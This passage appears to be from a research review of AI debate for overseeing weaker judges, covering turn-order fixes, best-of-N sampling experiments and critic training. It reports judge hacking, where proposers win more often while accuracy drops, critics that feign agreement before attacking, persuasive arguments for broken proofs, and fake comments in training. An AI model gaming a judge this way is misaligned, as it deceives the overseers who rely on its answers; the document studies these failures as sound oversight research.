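One remedy is for both debaters to write at the same time, each seeing only the statements from earlier rounds. Neither can answer the other's final statement, so the rules treat them alike. Irving and colleagues warn that this version may be noisier or harder to learn, because good play may involve random choices, as in rock-paper-scissors. Simultaneous writing also works only partly for a proposer and critic, since the critic has to see a solution before attacking it. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, the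 speeches became simultaneous after the proposer had presented the solution.

In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic. The critic learned to agree at first and attack in its last turn. They suggest making the final statements simultaneous, which would stop the critic from reading the proposer's last defence before attacking, although the attack could still come as a surprise. They also suggest a large penalty for the critic when the proposer shows that its criticism is spurious, but this would work only if the judge can recognise that it is.

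A developer could instead hold two debates on each question, with the speaking order reversed in the second, and ask the judge who did better overall. Suppose speaking second is worth 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, and Alice's arguments are better than Bob's by 0.1. She scores −0.1 when she speaks first and 0.3 when she speaks second, so she leads by 0.2 overall. Separate win-or-lose verdicts would not show her lead, because each debater would win once. The judge therefore has to read twice as much and compare the two debates.

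If the debaters swap the roles of proposer and critic, each offers a solution. The judge then learns which solution stood up better to criticism, though both may be wrong. If the judge always believes the critic, each debater wins once, as the critic, whatever they propose.

The third remedy is to move a fixed number of votes from the critic to the proposer, much as komi in Go gives White extra points. Suppose a judge votes eight times on each solution, and a harsh critic leaves correct solutions with three votes and wrong ones with one. A majority vote would reject them all. If the rules moved two votes to the proposer each time, correct solutions would win by five votes to three and wrong ones would lose by three to five. But if the critic wins all eight votes every time, no such adjustment can separate correct solutions from wrong ones. Irving and colleagues note more generally that win-or-lose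 verdicts can replace graded scores only if the verdicts are noisy enough relative to one side's advantage.

This komi might not affect training. Algorithms that compare several solutions to the same problem use only the differences between their scores, which stay the same if every solution gains two votes. Komi would affect training only if the reward depended on who won and not on the number of votes.

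It is also hard to choose the right komi. When both debaters have the same role, a developer can measure how often the second speaker wins and adjust the komi until it is half the time. When one debater proposes a solution and the other criticizes it, the correct win rate depends on how many solutions are right, which the developer does not know. The critic's advantage also changes as it learns.

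### Imitating self-play by sampling

Training runs are an expensive way to find out whether a critic should learn. Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried a cheaper method in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). Best-of-N means sampling N outputs and keeping the one that scores highest, which improves the score without changing the model. The researchers applied it to both sides, one inside the other:

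1. The model writes a number of solutions to a question.
2. It writes a number of critiques of each solution.
3. The judge reads each solution with each of its critiques and gives a probability that the solution is correct.
4. For each solution, the critic selects critiques that lower this probability. The result is the solution's value.
5. The proposer selects solutions with a high value, and the researchers check whether these are correct.

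Suppose there are two solutions with two critiques each, and the judge gives these probabilities:

| Solution | No critique | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Average of critiques | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| B (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Without a critic, the proposer chooses B. It still narrowly prefers B if the critic picks critiques at random, because B's average score is higher. If the critic always picks the most damaging critique, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.40, so the proposer chooses A. But a stronger critic can also lead the proposer to the wrong solution. If the second critique of A were a persuasive false accusation that lowered A's score to 0.30, the proposer would choose B.

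The actual procedure does not always take the most extreme item. It calculates how likely each item is to be the best of $n$ random draws from a pool of $N$. If the items are ranked from 1 (worst) to $N$ (best), the item with rank $r$ wins with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The critic prefers the item with the lowest score. With two critiques and two draws, it uses the more damaging one three quarters of the time. A's value is then 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.625, and B's is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 0.53. A proposer that also gets two draws chooses A three quarters of the time, so its accuracy is 75%. Against the random critic, it would choose B three quarters of the time, lowering its accuracy to 25%. The researchers can increase $n$ separately for each side without generating anything new.

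In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles with its reasoning turned off, and the weaker Qwen3.6-35B judged, giving its verdict in a single word. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming contests), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about patterns in coloured grids) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet solved in some attempts, but no more than 60% of them. For each question they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500.

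Selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles. On the programming problems, it raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, which is judge exploitation. Adding a critic that only followed its instructions raised accuracy on the programming problems and the Lean proofs and lowered the win rate. Optimising that critic with best-of-10 barely changed accuracy further on any of the three tasks.

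A rebuttal by the proposer raised accuracy further on the programs and puzzles, but on the Lean proofs it lowered accuracy and helped the proposer win more often. The judge had to answer in one word whether a proof would pass the computer's check, so a fluent argument for a broken proof may have easily misled it. On programs and puzzles, debate helped more than giving the proposer a similar amount of extra text to think in, but on Lean the extra thinking worked better.

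The experiment did not detect a benefit from optimising the critic, but there may still be one. It used only ten programming problems, and stronger selection makes the estimates noisier because it relies on fewer of the samples. When the proposer could reply, the results on these problems slightly favoured an optimised critic.

Arcadia Alignment also found that the effect varied between questions. On five of the programming problems, a stronger critic helped, apparently because it could find an input that made the program fail. On another, even the best critiques contained no working counterexample, and optimising the critic lowered accuracy.

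One of the published transcripts complicates this explanation. A program is supposed to calculate how many steps a random walk needs on average to visit every point of a star-shaped network, but its formula is wrong. After a weak critique, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique reduced this to zero by testing a network with a centre and two outer points. The formula gives 6 steps and the critique gives 4, but the correct answer is 5. The first step reaches one outer point. Each further trip out from the centre has an even chance of reaching the other, so the walk needs on average two more trips of two steps each. The weak critique covered the same network and wrongly gave 6, as the formula does. Both critiques contained a miscalculation, and the selection favoured the mistake that happened to contradict the program.

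A follow-up comment on the study gives another reason why optimising the critic added so little. Averaging the judge's scores over many critiques of each solution helped a lot, while looking for the most damaging critique hardly helped, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. The supposedly unoptimised critic was therefore already quite strong, because its score was an average over many critiques. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, each new solution received only one critique.

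### When an untrained critic helps

Without training any models, Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weak judge. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. They compared debate with consultancy, which has no critic. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything scores poorly on this measure, even if most solutions are correct.

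| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for Qwen3.5-122B was only 7.3 points, though still significant. In the three pairings that improved, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points. The share of correct solutions it rejected stayed about the same, so the judge had not simply become more likely to reject any solution.

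In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, critic and judge were about equally good at making that distinction, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. The judge's unaided skill did not predict whether debate would help.

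Elasky and colleagues sensibly recommend testing for both conditions before using debate. But they tried only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. Their critic was also free to agree with the proposer, which makes it more like a reviewer than an opponent. It would lose by agreeing under a zero-sum reward, and the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained did stop conceding. A critic that passes the test before training may therefore fail it afterward.

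### Does the critic have to learn too?

Kenton and colleagues came to a very different conclusion from Arcadia Alignment. In preliminary training runs, they used frozen critics, which did not learn alongside the proposer, and got results similar to or worse than training with no critic. They infer that training both sides together is essential, but they report the finding in one sentence and without figures, so it is weak evidence.

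The two groups disagree even about whether a fixed critic is better than none, possibly because their proposers searched with very different strength. Best-of-10 can make a solution at most ten times as likely, so a trick that appears in one of every million solutions would still appear in no more than one of every 100,000. Training has no such limit. Wells and colleagues point out that gradual weight updates can lead to behaviour that the original model would almost never show. The fake comments in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues may be an example.

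A fixed critic might therefore work against ten attempts but fail after thousands of updates. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that optimising the critic may help only once the proposer starts exploiting the fixed one. In some of its results with a critic, accuracy was already starting to fall as selection became stronger.

The frozen critics may also have been too weak. Sonnet was stronger than its judge, but if Elasky and colleagues are right, a critic no better than its judge should add nothing. Even a good frozen critic falls behind as the proposer improves, because the proposer's remaining mistakes become harder to find.

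The tasks differed too. A critic can name an input on which a program fails, or point to a cell that breaks the pattern in a grid puzzle. But in the mathematics problems that Kenton and colleagues used, finding a real flaw did not prove a solution wrong, because only the final answer counted.

Finally, sampling treats every question separately, so a trick that works on one cannot spread to the rest the way it can in training. When the proposer and critic share a network, practice at finding errors may also teach the network to avoid them in its own solutions. Training the critic could then improve the proposer even if the critic never became a better opponent.

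Five training runs that differ only in the critic could distinguish between most of these explanations. All five would use the same starting model, judge, problems and learning rate, and the same number of updates to the proposer.

| Run | Critic | What a difference from the run above would measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | |
| 2 | Frozen copy of the starting model | Having any critic |
| 3 | Frozen copy of the final critic from run 4 | Having a trained critic |
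| 4 | Separate network that learns alongside the proposer | Adapting to the proposer |
| 5 | Same network as the proposer | Sharing weights |

If run 2 kept up with run 4 at first but fell behind later, the likely cause would be the strength of the optimisation. If run 3 did as well as run 4, the critic would need to be good but not to keep learning. The researchers would have to track the judge's reliability as well as the proposer's accuracy, because training might have made the critic more misleading rather than more skilful.

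Repeating the runs on programming problems would test the effect of the task. Applying best-of-N to the same starting model and questions would show how well sampling predicts the results of training, a comparison that Arcadia Alignment plans to make. Each run would also need to be repeated with several random seeds, because Kenton and colleagues found only a small gain in peak accuracy.
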